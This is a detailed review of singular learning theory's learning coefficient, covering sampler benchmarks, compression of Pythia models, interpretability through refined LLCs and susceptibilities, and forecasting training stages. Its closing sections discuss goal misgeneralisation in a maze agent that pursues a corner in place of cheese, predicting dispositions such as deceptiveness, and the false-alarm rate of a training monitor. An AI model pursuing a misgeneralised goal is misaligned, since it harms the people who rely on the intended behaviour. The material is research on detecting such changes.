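Deep linear networks multiply the input by several matrices in turn. This is always equivalent to multiplying by a single matrix, but the loss landscape is highly degenerate. A formula by Miki Aoyagi gives the exact learning coefficient of these networks. For example, a network with two layers of width 100 has 20,000 parameters, and a regular model of that size would have a coefficient of 10,000. If the network has to reproduce a matrix of rank 50, whose outputs vary in only 50 independent directions, Aoyagi's formula gives a coefficient of 4,687.5.

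In papers that share authors and methods, Lau and colleagues and Furman and Lau generated many such networks with random depths and widths. They lowered the rank of about half the matrices at random, made synthetic data from each network, and compared the estimates with the formula. The estimates closely matched the formula in networks of up to 100 million parameters. They also matched when SGD had found the solution, which is closer to real use than starting at an exact minimum.

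Hitchcock and Hoogland corrected a flaw in this test. Aoyagi's formula gives the lowest coefficient among all perfect solutions, but a randomly generated solution might have a higher one. So they constructed solutions whose own coefficients they could calculate. Some were the most degenerate ("special") solutions, in networks of up to about 100 million parameters. Others were "generic" solutions, which are usually less degenerate. These were limited to networks below about 10,000 parameters, because calculating their coefficients becomes infeasible in larger ones.

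Hitchcock and Hoogland compared five samplers. Each gave an accurate average at some step size, but plain SGLD did so only at step sizes where a significant fraction of its runs failed numerically. Two adaptive versions, which adjust the step for each weight according to recent gradients, worked over a wider range of step sizes and varied less. Hitchcock and Hoogland recommend one of these, RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD, partly because its failures are easy to notice. When the step is too large, it returns values far above half the number of parameters, which is the upper limit for a learning coefficient. The other adaptive sampler's estimates worsen gradually, so they could mislead someone who did not know the true value.

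Accuracy also depended on the kind of solution. Plain SGLD was accurate at generic solutions but underestimated the coefficient at special ones. The adaptive samplers systematically overestimated it at generic solutions, and Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for this. Two momentum-based samplers did best across both kinds of solution in the small networks, so the recommendation for large networks is based only on special solutions.

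Linear networks also lack some of the shapes a loss landscape can have. Their coefficient always equals half the number of independent directions that lead away from the set of perfect solutions. The cross w₁²w₂² fits this rule, since one direction leads away from each arm and the coefficient is 1/2. The quartic valley w⁴ breaks it, because one direction leads away but the coefficient is 1/4. A sampler could pass every test on linear networks and still estimate the coefficient wrongly in valleys like w⁴.

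### Beyond linear networks

For nonlinear networks, Furman and Lau could only compare SGLD with another sampler, an older method that uses the whole dataset at each step and rejects some steps to correct its errors. They tested both on a small ReLU network with ten inputs, ten outputs and two hidden layers of 20 neurons, using datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples. The estimates agreed almost exactly, so SGLD's small batches did little harm here, and SGLD was much faster on large datasets. But both methods started from the same weights with the same step size, so they could have missed the same slow directions.

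Furman and Lau also tested whether the estimate is unaffected by the rescaling symmetry of ReLU neurons. It stayed constant, up to statistical error, over eight orders of magnitude of rescaling. However, they adjusted the sampler's steps by hand to match the rescaling they had applied. In a real network nobody knows the right adjustment, so the sampler has to learn it.

New mathematics is starting to supply reference values for the coefficient. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) gives a bound that can be calculated by repeated subtraction. The calculation starts with the number of weights going into neurons that the task does not need. It then subtracts the exponent of each power of x in the series for the activation function, smallest first, until nothing is left. Twice the bound is the number of exponents subtracted, with the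 last counted as a fraction if only part of it fits.

For Vaintrob's network of 128 tanh neurons learning to output zero, the upper bound on the learning coefficient is half the number of consecutive odd numbers, starting from 1, that add up to 128, counting a fraction of the last one. The first eleven sum to 121, and the remaining 7 is 7/23 of the twelfth, so the count is 11.30 and the bound is 5.65. Watanabe's exact formula gives the same value. An estimate well above such a bound must be wrong, but this check doesn't detect estimates that are too low.

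*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* derives exact coefficients for networks whose neurons square their input. For a typical solution with K neurons, d inputs and p outputs, the coefficient is K(d + p − 1)/2, until the network is wide enough to represent every function of its type. The formula subtracts one degree of freedom per neuron because these neurons also have a rescaling symmetry. In experiments on modular addition, the estimated LLC tracked the onset of generalisation. This is useful support from outside Timaeus, though the networks are far smaller than a modern language model.

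### Compressing language models

In 2025, Urdshals and colleagues measured the LLC of the largest network in any of these studies, Pythia-6.9B, an open language model with 6.9 billion parameters. They could not know its true coefficient, so they tested the theory's prediction that a network with a lower LLC should be easier to compress, because a degenerate solution tolerates imprecise weights.

They took checkpoints of Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, from training steps 2,000 to 90,000. For each one, they rounded every weight to the nearest of a limited number of evenly spaced values and found the smallest number of values that kept the rise in loss within 0.5. Checkpoints with higher LLC estimates needed more values. Over selected ranges of checkpoints, a straight line accounted for at least 98% of the variation in each model.

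The fit is impressive, but it may arise simply because the LLC estimate and the number of values needed both rise smoothly throughout training in most of the models. Almost any quantity that grows steadily during training would give a good fit, and when Urdshals and colleagues plotted the number of values against the training step instead, the curves looked similar. A stronger test would compare models at the same training step whose LLCs differ for another reason, such as their training data.

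Other kinds of compression gave less consistent results. When Urdshals and colleagues replaced weight matrices with products of thinner ones, compressibility mostly followed the LLC, but in the 6.9-billion-parameter model the curve flattened late in training. Adding random noise in proportion to each weight gave the expected pattern, but adding the same amount of noise to every weight gave no clear pattern. Removing attention heads produced curves too irregular to compare with the LLC. The noise tests also closely resemble the LLC estimate, because both measure how much the loss rises when the weights are disturbed.

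The absolute values are much harder to believe. The estimates are in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of parameters, and Urdshals and colleagues list this among the serious problems with current practice. Their own argument about compression shows how large the mismatch is. It predicts that the number of bits needed per weight is roughly

(λ/d) · log₂(1/ε),

where d is the number of parameters and ε the allowed rise in loss. For the largest model, with ε = 0.5, a difference of 100 in λ should change the requirement by about 0.000000014 bits per weight. Nobody could detect that by rounding weights. The experiment supports the predicted direction of the relationship, but the estimates cannot be coefficients on the scale that the formula requires.

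The size of the disturbance may be part of the problem. At nβ = 30, an estimate of 100 corresponds to an average rise in loss of 3.3. If that is the loss per token, as the paper defines it, the sampled networks are far worse than the trained one, and their loss has risen more than six times as much as the compression test allowed. They would also be far from the limit that defines the coefficient, which would add to Vaintrob's doubt that estimates in real networks ever settle. If the software instead added up the loss over each passage of 2,048 tokens, the rise per token would be tiny.

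One estimate for the 6.9-billion-parameter model took about 3.5 hours on an H200, a data-centre graphics processor, which is fast enough to repeat at dozens of checkpoints. But that estimate used only 400 sampling steps across the four chains. At the same speed, the 50,000 steps that Hitchcock and Hoogland used for each linear network would take about 18 days. For a large model, checking whether the chains have converged could take much longer than the estimate itself.

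### When a ranking is enough

Many uses of the LLC require only a correct ranking of the estimates. A researcher looking for a stage of training in which the network becomes simpler needs to know that the coefficient fell, but not its true value. Lau and colleagues compared estimates in this way for ResNet18, an image classifier. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum each led to lower LLC estimates and better accuracy on new images, even though the training loss was zero in most runs and so could not be used to distinguish them. The researchers said they could not calibrate the values, and recommended comparing models that differ in only one respect.

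Hitchcock and Hoogland's benchmark supports this use. They counted how often a sampler put two networks in the right order and found that the adaptive samplers began to rank well at smaller step sizes than they needed for accurate values. In a small language model with four attention layers, RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD also gave consistent curves for one attention head during training across a range of step sizes, while plain SGLD did not.

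A ranking is still only reliable if the bias is similar for all the networks in it. In the small linear networks, the biases differed but happened to preserve the ranking. Plain SGLD gave values too low at the most degenerate solutions, and the adaptive samplers gave values too high at the less degenerate ones, so both exaggerated a real difference. Between two architectures, or between a model before and after fine-tuning, the bias could just as well shrink or reverse the difference. For this reason, Urdshals and colleagues studied one model at a time with fixed settings, and they hypothesize that the remaining effect of temperature does not distort the comparison.

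Ranking solutions correctly is not enough for forecasting. The expected error λ/n and the description length λ log n both depend on the coefficient's actual value, and the crossover between a simple solution and an accurate one depends on the gap between their coefficients. In the earlier example, where the gap was 50, the accurate solution took over at about 670,000 examples. A sampler that returned exactly half of every true coefficient would still rank every pair of solutions correctly, but it would put that crossover at about 317,000 examples.

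## Does the loss landscape reveal a model's internal structure?

Researchers might also be able to use the sampling method to find a network's circuits, possibly without needing the coefficient's true value. If circuits affect how the network's loss responds to small changes in the weights, researchers could infer the circuits from those responses, perhaps without knowing in advance what to look for.

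### How an algorithm shapes the loss around it

Suppose two weights affect a network's output only through their sum. Raising one and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the output unchanged, so the loss is flat in that direction, and this flatness reflects how the network computes. Murfet and Troiani hypothesise that, much more generally, the geometry of the loss near a model encodes the model's internal structure. They call this view structural Bayesianism because the posterior depends on that geometry and so can reflect the structure. Wang and Murfet take it to imply that averages over the posterior near a trained network carry information about its circuits.

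The hypothesis has weaker and stronger versions. Geometry might only correlate with structure, for example if the heads that matter most are also the most tightly constrained. It might identify structure, so that a researcher could tell from the measurements alone which heads form a circuit. Or it might determine structure, so that two different algorithms could never have the same geometry. Interpretability needs geometry to at least identify structure. That claim would be doubtful if the measurements recovered only what people already knew, or if measurements that need less compute worked just as well.

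Murfet and Troiani have an exact result for Turing machines. They imagine a simulator that sometimes misreads the machine's code. For each entry i of the code, let gᵢ(x) be the number of single misreadings of that entry that spoil the answer on input x. At a correct program,

½ · ∂²H/∂wᵢ∂wⱼ = average over x of gᵢ(x) · gⱼ(x),

where H is a polynomial with the same learning coefficient as the loss. If misreading entry i spoils some inputs and misreading entry j spoils only others, the product is always zero. A program that handles two kinds of input by separate routes therefore leaves a block of zeros in the table of second derivatives. For a small machine that checks whether a string of As and Bs contains an A, H curves in only four of 30 directions. For neural networks, the link between structure and geometry remains a hypothesis.

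### One head, one kind of text

The simplest tool is the refined LLC. The weight-refined version is the LLC of a single component, such as an attention head, with the other weights frozen. The data-refined version keeps the trained network but measures the loss on a different kind of text, such as code. A researcher can combine the two, for example to ask how tightly code constrains one head.

In 2024, Wang and colleagues applied this to the three-million-parameter language model from the studies of training stages, which has two layers of eight attention heads each. They first classified the heads by other means, such as which tokens each head attends to. Some heads attend to the previous token or the current one, and two are induction heads. They called the rest multigram heads, because these mostly help to predict common combinations of tokens. Then they tracked each head's refined LLC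 through training and used a clustering algorithm to group the curves by shape, and the resulting groups matched the head types.

The data-refined LLC led to a falsifiable prediction. Code repeats variable names and syntax, so Wang and colleagues expected induction heads to have higher LLCs on code than on the full training data, and multigram heads to have lower ones. They found both patterns. The two induction heads had almost equal LLCs on the full data, but one had a much higher LLC on code. When the researchers removed each head in turn, the examples on which the model's predictions worsened most without that head had more punctuation and special characters.

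This is good evidence of correlation but weaker evidence of identification, because the clustering algorithm returned unlabelled groups and the researchers needed the earlier classification to say what each group did. The estimate may also be too low on code. The network was trained on a mixture of texts, so its weights need not be at a minimum of the loss on code alone, and any remaining slope lowers the estimate.

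### Responses to a single token

A refined LLC gives one number for a head and a whole body of text, while susceptibilities, introduced by Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) in *Structural Inference*, give one for a head and a single token in its context. The idea comes from physics, where a material's magnetic susceptibility measures how strongly it magnetises in a weak field. Here the weak field is a change in the training data that makes token y slightly more common after context x, and the response is the resulting change in the head's slack.

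Nobody has to retrain the network to measure this. Changing the data slightly reweights the posterior samples, and the rate at which an average changes under such a reweighting is a covariance. For head C, the susceptibility is

χ = −Cov[ φ_C(w), ℓ_xy(w) − L(w) ],

where φ_C is the rise in overall loss when only the weights of C vary (its average is the slack), ℓ_xy is the loss on token y after context x, and L is the average loss over all tokens.

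For example, suppose three random disturbances of a head raise the overall loss by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and raise the loss on one token by 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. The token's loss rises more than average each time, and its susceptibility is about −0.013. Baker and colleagues read a negative value as the head "expressing" the token, or helping to predict it, and a positive value as "suppression", which could mean that the head makes the model more likely to predict a different continuation.

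The second reading is too strong, because a positive value can just mean that a token depends on the head less than the average token does. For example, if the same disturbances leave another token's loss unchanged, that token's susceptibility is about +0.007, even though the head has no effect on it.

Baker and colleagues look for structure by arranging the susceptibilities in a matrix with a row for each token in context and a column for each head. They then apply principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the rows vary most, then the perpendicular direction in which they vary most, and so on. Each direction pairs a pattern across heads with a pattern across tokens. They hope that if a group of heads works together on one kind of text, a single direction will pick out both the heads and the text.

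### A circuit that researchers already knew

Baker and colleagues tried this on the same small language model. They sampled 20,000 tokens from each of several datasets, including code, patents and legal opinions, and analysed the two layers separately. In both layers, the first component was nearly uniform across heads. It accounted for 95.3% of the variation in the first layer and 99.1% in the second, and separated the starts of words from their ends.

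Some of this agreement between heads comes from how the covariance is estimated. A head's slack comes from samples in which only that head's weights vary, but a token's average excess loss comes from samples in which every weight varies. Each head's score for a token therefore includes the token's response to noise in the whole network, multiplied by the head's slack. This term would make the heads look alike even if they did quite different things.

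The second component accounted for only 1.8% and 0.4% of the variation, but it was positive for every head in the induction circuit and negative for all the others. It also separated repeated sequences from word endings. The same was true in three more networks trained from different random starts. The match is unlikely to be chance, because there are 127 ways to split eight heads into two groups, and a random split would match the circuit in both layers about once in 16,000 tries.

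It is less certain that someone who had never heard of induction heads would have found the circuit. They would have had to take seriously a direction that accounts for less than half a percent of the variation in the second layer. The third component involves a less familiar structure. It was positive for five heads, three of which earlier work had linked to matching brackets. One of the other two mostly handles phrases made of a verb and a particle, which Baker and colleagues suggest might count as a loose kind of bracketing.

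Baker and colleagues also compared susceptibilities with ablation, the standard method, which sets a head's output to zero and measures the damage. For two heads on two datasets, a token's susceptibility had almost no correlation with the change in its loss after ablation. They take this to show that susceptibilities carry new information. Noise could also explain the low correlation, but noise would not recover the induction circuit four times. The result does show that a susceptibility cannot be used to measure how much a head matters to a particular prediction.

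The method needs a separate sampling run for every head. Baker and colleagues estimate that running it on one checkpoint costs around $2,000 for a Pythia model with 410 million parameters and $5,000 for one with 1.4 billion.

### Structures that nobody was looking for

A better test of identification is whether the method finds something new. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) used the same network and combined the 16 heads into one matrix, so that each token in context became a point in 16 dimensions. They plotted the points in two dimensions at four checkpoints using UMAP, which tries to keep neighbouring points close together. The points formed a long, thin shape, which they called the "rainbow serpent" because different kinds of token formed coloured bands along it.

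The serpent grew thicker as the induction circuit formed. Between steps 9,000 and 17,500, the second principal component's share of the variation among induction tokens rose from 2.3% to 6.4%. But when both layers were combined in one matrix, the component's sign no longer set the circuit apart. The component was broadly positive for the first layer and negative for the second, and the induction heads stood out only as the least negative in their layer. Someone would probably have to know about the circuit already to find it this way.

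The new discovery was a "spacing fin", a group of space characters that separated from the main body during training and later rejoined it. Each follows other spaces, and those further out along the fin follow longer runs of spaces. UMAP can distort distances, but the group stayed separate when Wang and colleagues changed UMAP's main setting from 45 neighbours to 125. They infer that the network has learned to count spaces, perhaps using many heads. They offered no mechanism, and noted that the fin's prominence probably depends on how their tokenizer splits text. The method led them to a new phenomenon, and they identified which tokens the network treats alike, but they did not identify the algorithm it applies to those tokens.

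In *Towards Spectroscopy* (January 2026), Gordon, Baker and colleagues extended the search to Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters. They took 60,000 tokens in context from each of 13 datasets and linked each token to its nearest neighbours in susceptibility space. They then looked for groups with low conductance, meaning few links lead outside the group. They found 510 such clusters, which a language model labelled and the researchers checked. In a random sample of 30, most clusters had a single theme that fitted more than 90% of their members.

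The clusters reflect how a token is used, not just how it is spelled. An asterisk falls into one cluster when it means multiplication and another when it marks emphasis. "Will", "must", "should" and "would" share a cluster when they follow a subject. About half of the clusters (259) also matched a feature that a sparse autoencoder had found in the larger Pythia-70M, though a cluster built around one repeated token is easy to match.

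Gordon and colleagues explain the clusters by decomposing the data into "modes", which are statistical patterns relating contexts to the tokens that follow them. Two tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons should have similar susceptibilities, provided the model has learned the relevant pattern. On this account, the similarity comes from the data, so any model that had learned the pattern would show it. A cluster is therefore evidence that Pythia-14M responds to closing quotation marks, for example, as a single category, but two models that predict them by different mechanisms could produce the same cluster.

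The results in larger models fit this reading. Gordon and colleagues measured susceptibilities in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and found that the original clusters were still much more cohesive than random groups. When they searched the larger models for clusters from scratch, they found only 241 to 358. Larger models presumably contain more structure, so the search must be missing some. Gordon and colleagues suggest that sampling is harder in more dimensions, or that the larger models respond to so many patterns that the clusters become hard to tell apart.

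Simpler methods also find groups of this kind. Gordon and colleagues cite Michaud and others, who group tokens by the gradient of their loss without posterior sampling, and Dalvi and others, who found 1,000 clusters in the activations of BERT, an older language model. Most of the gradient clusters each involve predicting a single token, so susceptibilities may be better at grouping different tokens that share a function. Running all the methods on the same tokens and the same model would show how much the sampling adds.

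### Machines whose structure is known exactly

Nobody has a complete list of a language model's true structures to check results against. *Interpretability for Turing Machines* (Snikkers, Salazar and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by measuring susceptibilities in finite automata, simple machines that read a string one symbol at a time and move between a few internal states. The task was to accept strings that contain an A or a 0. The study used 38,019 machines that all gave the right answers on a fixed set of test strings, so those answers could not distinguish one machine from another.

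Some of these machines pass every string they accept through one set of intermediate states and every string they reject through another, while others use the same states for both. Snikkers and colleagues proved, under some conditions on how errors spread through the simulation, that using separate states constrains the susceptibility matrix. In the block that pairs accepted strings with the states reserved for rejection, all the rows are mixtures of at most two patterns, and the same holds for rejected strings and the states reserved for acceptance. They also proved that if swapping certain symbols and states leaves a machine unchanged, the same swap leaves its matrix unchanged.

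These theorems only show how a given structure affects the measurements. Identification requires inferring the structure from the measurements. In the experiments, a machine in this collection kept its work separate if and only if some division of its states gave two blocks with this property, so a researcher with only the susceptibility matrices could have sorted the machines correctly. This is the clearest case of identification in any of these studies, though it covers only tiny machines and one property that the researchers had defined beforehand.

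Snikkers and colleagues also constructed a small example in which susceptibilities detect something that the Hessian's measure of curvature cannot. If curvature contained everything useful about real networks, researchers could compute it directly and would not need singular learning theory.

### A test in a billion-parameter model

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, tested this in a real language model, Pythia-1B. They work at the University of California, Los Angeles, outside the group that developed these tools. The model had to predict the next closing bracket in a string of nested brackets, a task with a known solution. The researchers first identified a circuit of 26 components without using any geometry. To check it, they took the relevant components and removed the signal that records which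 brackets are open. Accuracy on new strings fell from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing random signals of the same size barely changed accuracy.

Next they measured the geometry of all 144 attention heads and feed-forward layers at 154 checkpoints. They found that SGLD with standard settings moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. Pulling the samples back hard enough to prevent this left them with almost no information from the data. So they drew their own samples and kept only weight changes that preserved the predictions.

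At the final checkpoint, removing components with higher LLC estimates also tended to do more damage, with a rank correlation of 0.64 (1 would be perfect agreement). On brackets in natural text, the correlation fell to 0.16. Ji and colleagues note that they had not identified the circuit on natural text. But the comparison depends only on the effects of removing components, so the lower correlation suggests that the agreement may not extend far beyond artificial strings.

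They also asked whether geometry and importance change at the same time during training. The table gives the median correlation between changes in three measures of a component and changes in the damage from removing it.

| Measure | Correlation with the component's own importance | Correlation with the typical component's importance |
|---|---|---|
| Total curvature | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Number of constrained directions | 0.40 | 0.13 |
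| Sensitivity to scaling the component's output | 0.97 | 0.12 |

Total curvature shows when the model as a whole is changing but gives little information about which component is responsible. The number of constrained directions is the closest of the three to a learning coefficient, and it does give information about individual components. Among the 26 components of the circuit, however, its correlation was only 0.09. Ji and colleagues explain that these components became more important by acting more strongly in directions that the data already constrained, which a count of directions does not measure.

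The simplest measure was by far the best. It records how much the predictions change when a component's output is scaled slightly up or down, and it requires no sampling of weights. This scaling is close to a mild form of ablation, so some of the agreement is unsurprising, but the measure is still a strong baseline for any method based on the posterior.

Ji and colleagues also calculated that, at a typical setting, 0.032% of the estimate came from anything beyond curvature. The estimate kept growing as they raised the inverse temperature, because there was no gap between large and small curvatures. Vaintrob's objection predicts this behaviour. So where the samples preserve the model's predictions, the LLC estimate in this network is in effect a count of curved directions, and the singular part of the theory adds almost nothing.

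The study covers one model and one task. It also leaves susceptibilities largely untested, because they compare a head's responses to different tokens, while Ji and colleagues gave each component a single score. A comparable test would check whether the 26 components can be identified from the susceptibility matrix alone.

### Can different algorithms look the same?

Wang and Murfet used the LLC to distinguish two ways of checking brackets that had the same training loss. A single number like the LLC cannot determine an algorithm, though, because very different algorithms can have the same value. The full geometry contains far more information, but Murfet and Troiani do not claim that it determines an algorithm either.

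They point out that the geometry of a Turing machine depends on the simulator that runs it. A simulator could recognise part of a program and look up the answer in a table instead of executing the code. Any structure inside that part would then disappear from the geometry, even though the program had not changed. They add that for most methods of turning programs into a continuous space, there is no reason to expect a deep relationship between geometry and structure. They chose their own method so that each small change in the parameters corresponds to a definite kind of error in the computation.

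Neural networks leave less room for choice, since training acts on the weights themselves. But no one has proven that small changes in weights correspond to meaningful changes in a network's algorithm, as misread symbols do for a Turing machine. The measurements can also change when the algorithm does not, because attention heads have a rescaling symmetry like that of ReLU neurons. A head compares tokens using two matrices, and doubling one while halving the other leaves every prediction the same. Yet random noise of a fixed size then raises the loss about four times as much as before when added to the halved matrix, and about a quarter as much when added to the doubled one. A sampler that disturbs all weights equally could therefore give different susceptibilities for two heads that do the same thing.

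## Can it predict dispositions or warn of dangerous changes in training?

Developers might be able to use the loss landscape without reading circuits from it. One hope is that they could use the learning coefficient to predict which of several solutions training will select, and therefore the model's disposition (how it tends to behave, including in situations that training did not cover). A more modest hope is that by tracking the coefficient during training, they would notice an important change and could stop to investigate. Researchers have explored both ideas in small networks. Their results are stronger evidence where they used the theory to predict an outcome than where they used it to explain one they had already seen.

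### Which solution comes first

Carroll and colleagues studied transformers that approached ridge regression, which works on new tasks, before specialising in their training tasks. Panwar and colleagues had already reported this reversal in 2024, so the explanation came after the fact, but Carroll and colleagues could still check it against measurements. Besides the rise in the memorising solution's LLC, they found that the loss gap between the two methods shrank with more training tasks, as the explanation required.

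They estimated those LLCs from fully trained networks, some of which had reached one solution and some the other. Forecasting which solution a new network will reach in this way would first require examples of both. Developers would probably not have both for a disposition such as deceptiveness.

In modular addition, the solutions can appear in the opposite order, with the memorising solution first and the generalising one last. A network learns its training examples almost perfectly but does badly on held-out examples for a long time, then quite suddenly gets those right too. This is called grokking, and Power and colleagues described it in 2022. Carroll and colleagues note that their tradeoff between loss and complexity does not account for this order. When the training losses are nearly equal, the main terms of the free energy formula always favour the lower LLC, so any Bayesian explanation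 of the order has to come from the smaller terms.

At an October 2023 hackathon, Panickssery and Vaintrob tested whether the LLC distinguishes general solutions from memorised ones (*Investigating the Learning Coefficient of Modular Addition*). They trained some networks to add modulo a prime p and others to reproduce a random table, which a network can only memorise. Theory implied that the LLC should grow in proportion to p for addition and to p² for memorisation. The estimates were about 8p for addition and, up to p = 25, about 0.8p² plus a constant for the random tables. At p = 23, these formulas give about 184 for addition and, without the constant, about 423 for the random tables.

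This was a genuine prediction about scaling, and Panickssery and Vaintrob had expected to miss the theoretical values by more than a factor of ten. The theoretical minimum for addition was 4p, and they explained the extra factor of two afterwards, suggesting that the networks run at least two circuits at once. But the two groups of networks learned different tasks, so the experiment did not test whether the LLC predicts which solution a network will learn when both are available.

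Panickssery and Vaintrob also followed the estimate during training on addition. They reported that it tracked the loss on held-out examples, even though they computed it only from training data. A reader of the post could not tell from the curve when generalisation began. The estimate started to rise more steeply, but the falling training loss could explain that. Panickssery and Vaintrob warn that estimates are much more sensitive to the sampler's settings at checkpoints taken before training finishes.

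*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, by Cullen and colleagues, reports a larger experiment. They trained networks with 1,024 hidden neurons to add modulo 53, from 100 random starts. On average, the LLC rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on held-out examples climbed. An observer who knew this pattern might have taken the peak as a sign that generalisation was coming, but an estimate of the total curvature also peaked before the transition. The two measures diverged only afterwards, when the LLC kept falling and the curvature began to rise.

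Cullen and colleagues describe grokking as a move from a memorising solution with a higher LLC to a generalising one with a lower LLC. Their claim about this order rests on the measured curve, because their formulas do not establish it. For these networks, the formulas give a coefficient of at most about 27,000 for the memorising solution and about 81,000 for a typical generalising solution. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first treats the weights going into the hidden neurons as frozen. They also allow that a trained network may effectively use only some of its neurons, which would lower the second figure. The network would have to use about a third of its neurons or fewer for that figure to fall below the first.

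They do not derive the time of the transition either, but treat it as a question about the optimiser and study it by measurement. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, investigated timing with a hypothesis modelled on the Arrhenius law of chemistry, in which reactions slow exponentially as the energy barrier rises. The paper also covers how the LLC scales with a problem's difficulty. Some of its experiments recovered known scaling laws, and others departed from theory.

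### Pentagons and hexagons

The most precise forecast comes from *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023), which studied a network with only 18 parameters. The network compresses six inputs into two numbers and then tries to reconstruct the inputs. It represents each input as an arrow in the plane, and in many of its solutions the arrows point to the corners of a regular polygon. A pentagon represents five inputs and leaves one out, while a hexagon represents all six.

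Chen and colleagues calculated the loss and the exact learning coefficient of both shapes. The pentagon has a loss of 0.06874 and a coefficient of 7, and the hexagon has a loss of 0.04819 and a coefficient of 8.5. With a correction for the prior, the free energy formula predicts that the posterior should switch from pentagon to hexagon at about 601 examples, compared with about 445 without the correction. The researchers then sampled the posterior, using ten datasets of each size, and found the switch between 600 and 700 examples. They did not fit any part of the calculation to those samples, so this is strong evidence that the formula can predict what a Bayesian learner does.

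Chen and colleagues also ran ordinary training, using SGD, on 1,000 examples. The same formula puts the odds there at about 1,700 to 1 in favour of the hexagon, but they never saw SGD move from the pentagon to the hexagon. A forecast based on the posterior would have been wrong about these runs. Chen and colleagues suggest that the move may be possible but very unlikely at any one step. Distance between two regions, or a barrier of high loss between them, can also affect SGD but not the posterior.

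SGD did move between other shapes. To make these moves easier to see, the researchers started 30 runs near a poor four-sided solution, and fewer than ten had a transition. In each case the loss dropped and the LLC estimate jumped, a pattern they call "opposing staircases". Some estimates were negative, but the estimates still ranked the shapes correctly.

Chen and colleagues proposed that each transition in training has a Bayesian counterpart, a transition between the same two solutions. Their calculations supported this for all but two of the observed transitions, where the result was inconclusive. Even if the hypothesis is true, a Bayesian transition may never happen in training, as with the pentagon and the hexagon.

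### Stages in a small language model

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), a later version of the in-context learning study described earlier, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues used the LLC to find changes without specifying them in advance. They estimated the LLC throughout the training of the three-million-parameter language model, smoothed the curve, and divided training into stages at the points where the curve levelled off. Then they searched for changes in behaviour and internal structure that matched each stage.

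| Training steps | Main change found |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | Learns common pairs of tokens |
| 900–6,500 | Learns longer phrases and uses position in the text |
| 6,500–8,500 | Heads that attend to the previous token form |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form and in-context learning appears |
| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

Training from other random starts gave similar stages, so the boundaries are repeatable, but the researchers interpreted them after the fact. They drew the boundaries on finished runs and chose what to measure partly based on earlier work on the induction circuit.

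In hindsight, the LLC curve contained something like a warning, because it fell during the third stage, before the induction heads formed. The fall came perhaps 2,000 steps before in-context learning, but someone watching at the time would have had no reason to expect that ability in particular.

Their second network may be more relevant to safety. It had about 50,000 parameters and learned the same kind of regression from examples as Carroll and colleagues' transformers. Between steps 40,000 and 320,000, its LLC fell. Its performance on typical inputs kept improving, but it got worse at learning from sequences with unusually large inputs. Many weights in one of its final components went to zero, and its answer came to depend on only a few internal dimensions.

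Here the LLC fell while the model was becoming less reliable in unfamiliar conditions, and the loss on ordinary data would not have revealed the problem. But the fall did not show what the weakness was. The researchers found it by testing larger inputs, and a developer who ran that test regularly would have found it without the LLC.

### A mouse that heads for the corner

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to reinforcement learning, which developers increasingly use to train agents. It replaces the loss with the regret, which is the difference between the highest possible expected reward and the expected reward of the agent's current policy (its rule for choosing actions).

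They proved that an idealised posterior over policies obeys the same kind of free energy formula, so the crossover between simple and accurate solutions described earlier also applies to policies. The proof requires that no episode can earn more than the best expected reward from its starting point. This holds in a deterministic maze, but it can fail where an agent can earn more through luck.

Elliott and colleagues used the theorem to predict that training would move in jumps from simple, high-regret policies to complex, low-regret ones, and that the LLC would rise at each jump. They predicted only the direction of these changes, and the toy model had already shown a similar pattern. They tested the prediction on a simulated mouse looking for cheese in an 11-by-11 grid. In many training episodes the cheese was in the top-left corner, and in the rest it could be anywhere. The table gives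 LLC estimates from 25 runs.

| Phase | What the mouse does | Mean LLC estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left at random | 28 | 6 |
| 2 | Heads for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 | 47 |
| 3 | Heads straight for the cheese | 329 | 85 |

Phase 2 resembles goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent learns to pursue something that coincided with reward in training instead of the intended goal. Elliott and colleagues point out that stopping one of their runs at step 2,000 would have produced a mouse that pursued the corner.

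The LLC did not reveal this goal. The researchers recognised the phases by comparing the mouse's action probabilities with their own written descriptions, which was feasible because the maze has only 14,520 possible states. The LLC also rose most when the mouse switched from seeking the corner to seeking the cheese, so a monitor that treated every jump as a danger would have given its strongest warning just as the agent acquired the intended goal.

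If the cheese is always in the corner during training, the two goals earn the same reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues had already found that agents then learn to seek the corner. The theory would explain this if corner-seeking also has the lower LLC in that setting. A stronger test would be to measure the LLCs of several possible goals first, then predict which one new agents will learn in a maze nobody has tried.

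Elliott and colleagues found a linear formula that describes well when phase 2 begins, but it does not use the LLC. Its inputs are two training settings: how often the cheese can appear anywhere, and how much the agent values later rewards. The formula accounted for 99.3% of the variation, with a relative error of at most 9.1%. These figures come from the runs used to fit the formula, and they have not yet tested it on new ones.

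### What an alarm would need

An alarm has to be right often enough that people act on it. If a developer checks a training run 1,000 times and two of those checks coincide with a dangerous change, a monitor that catches both but also reacts to 5% of the harmless checks would raise about 50 false alarms. The existing experiments give no false-alarm rate because the researchers did not set a threshold in advance and apply it to new runs. But the experiments contain possible sources of false alarms. The mouse's LLC drifted down late in phase 3 while its policy hardly changed, and Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change in the last stage of either network.

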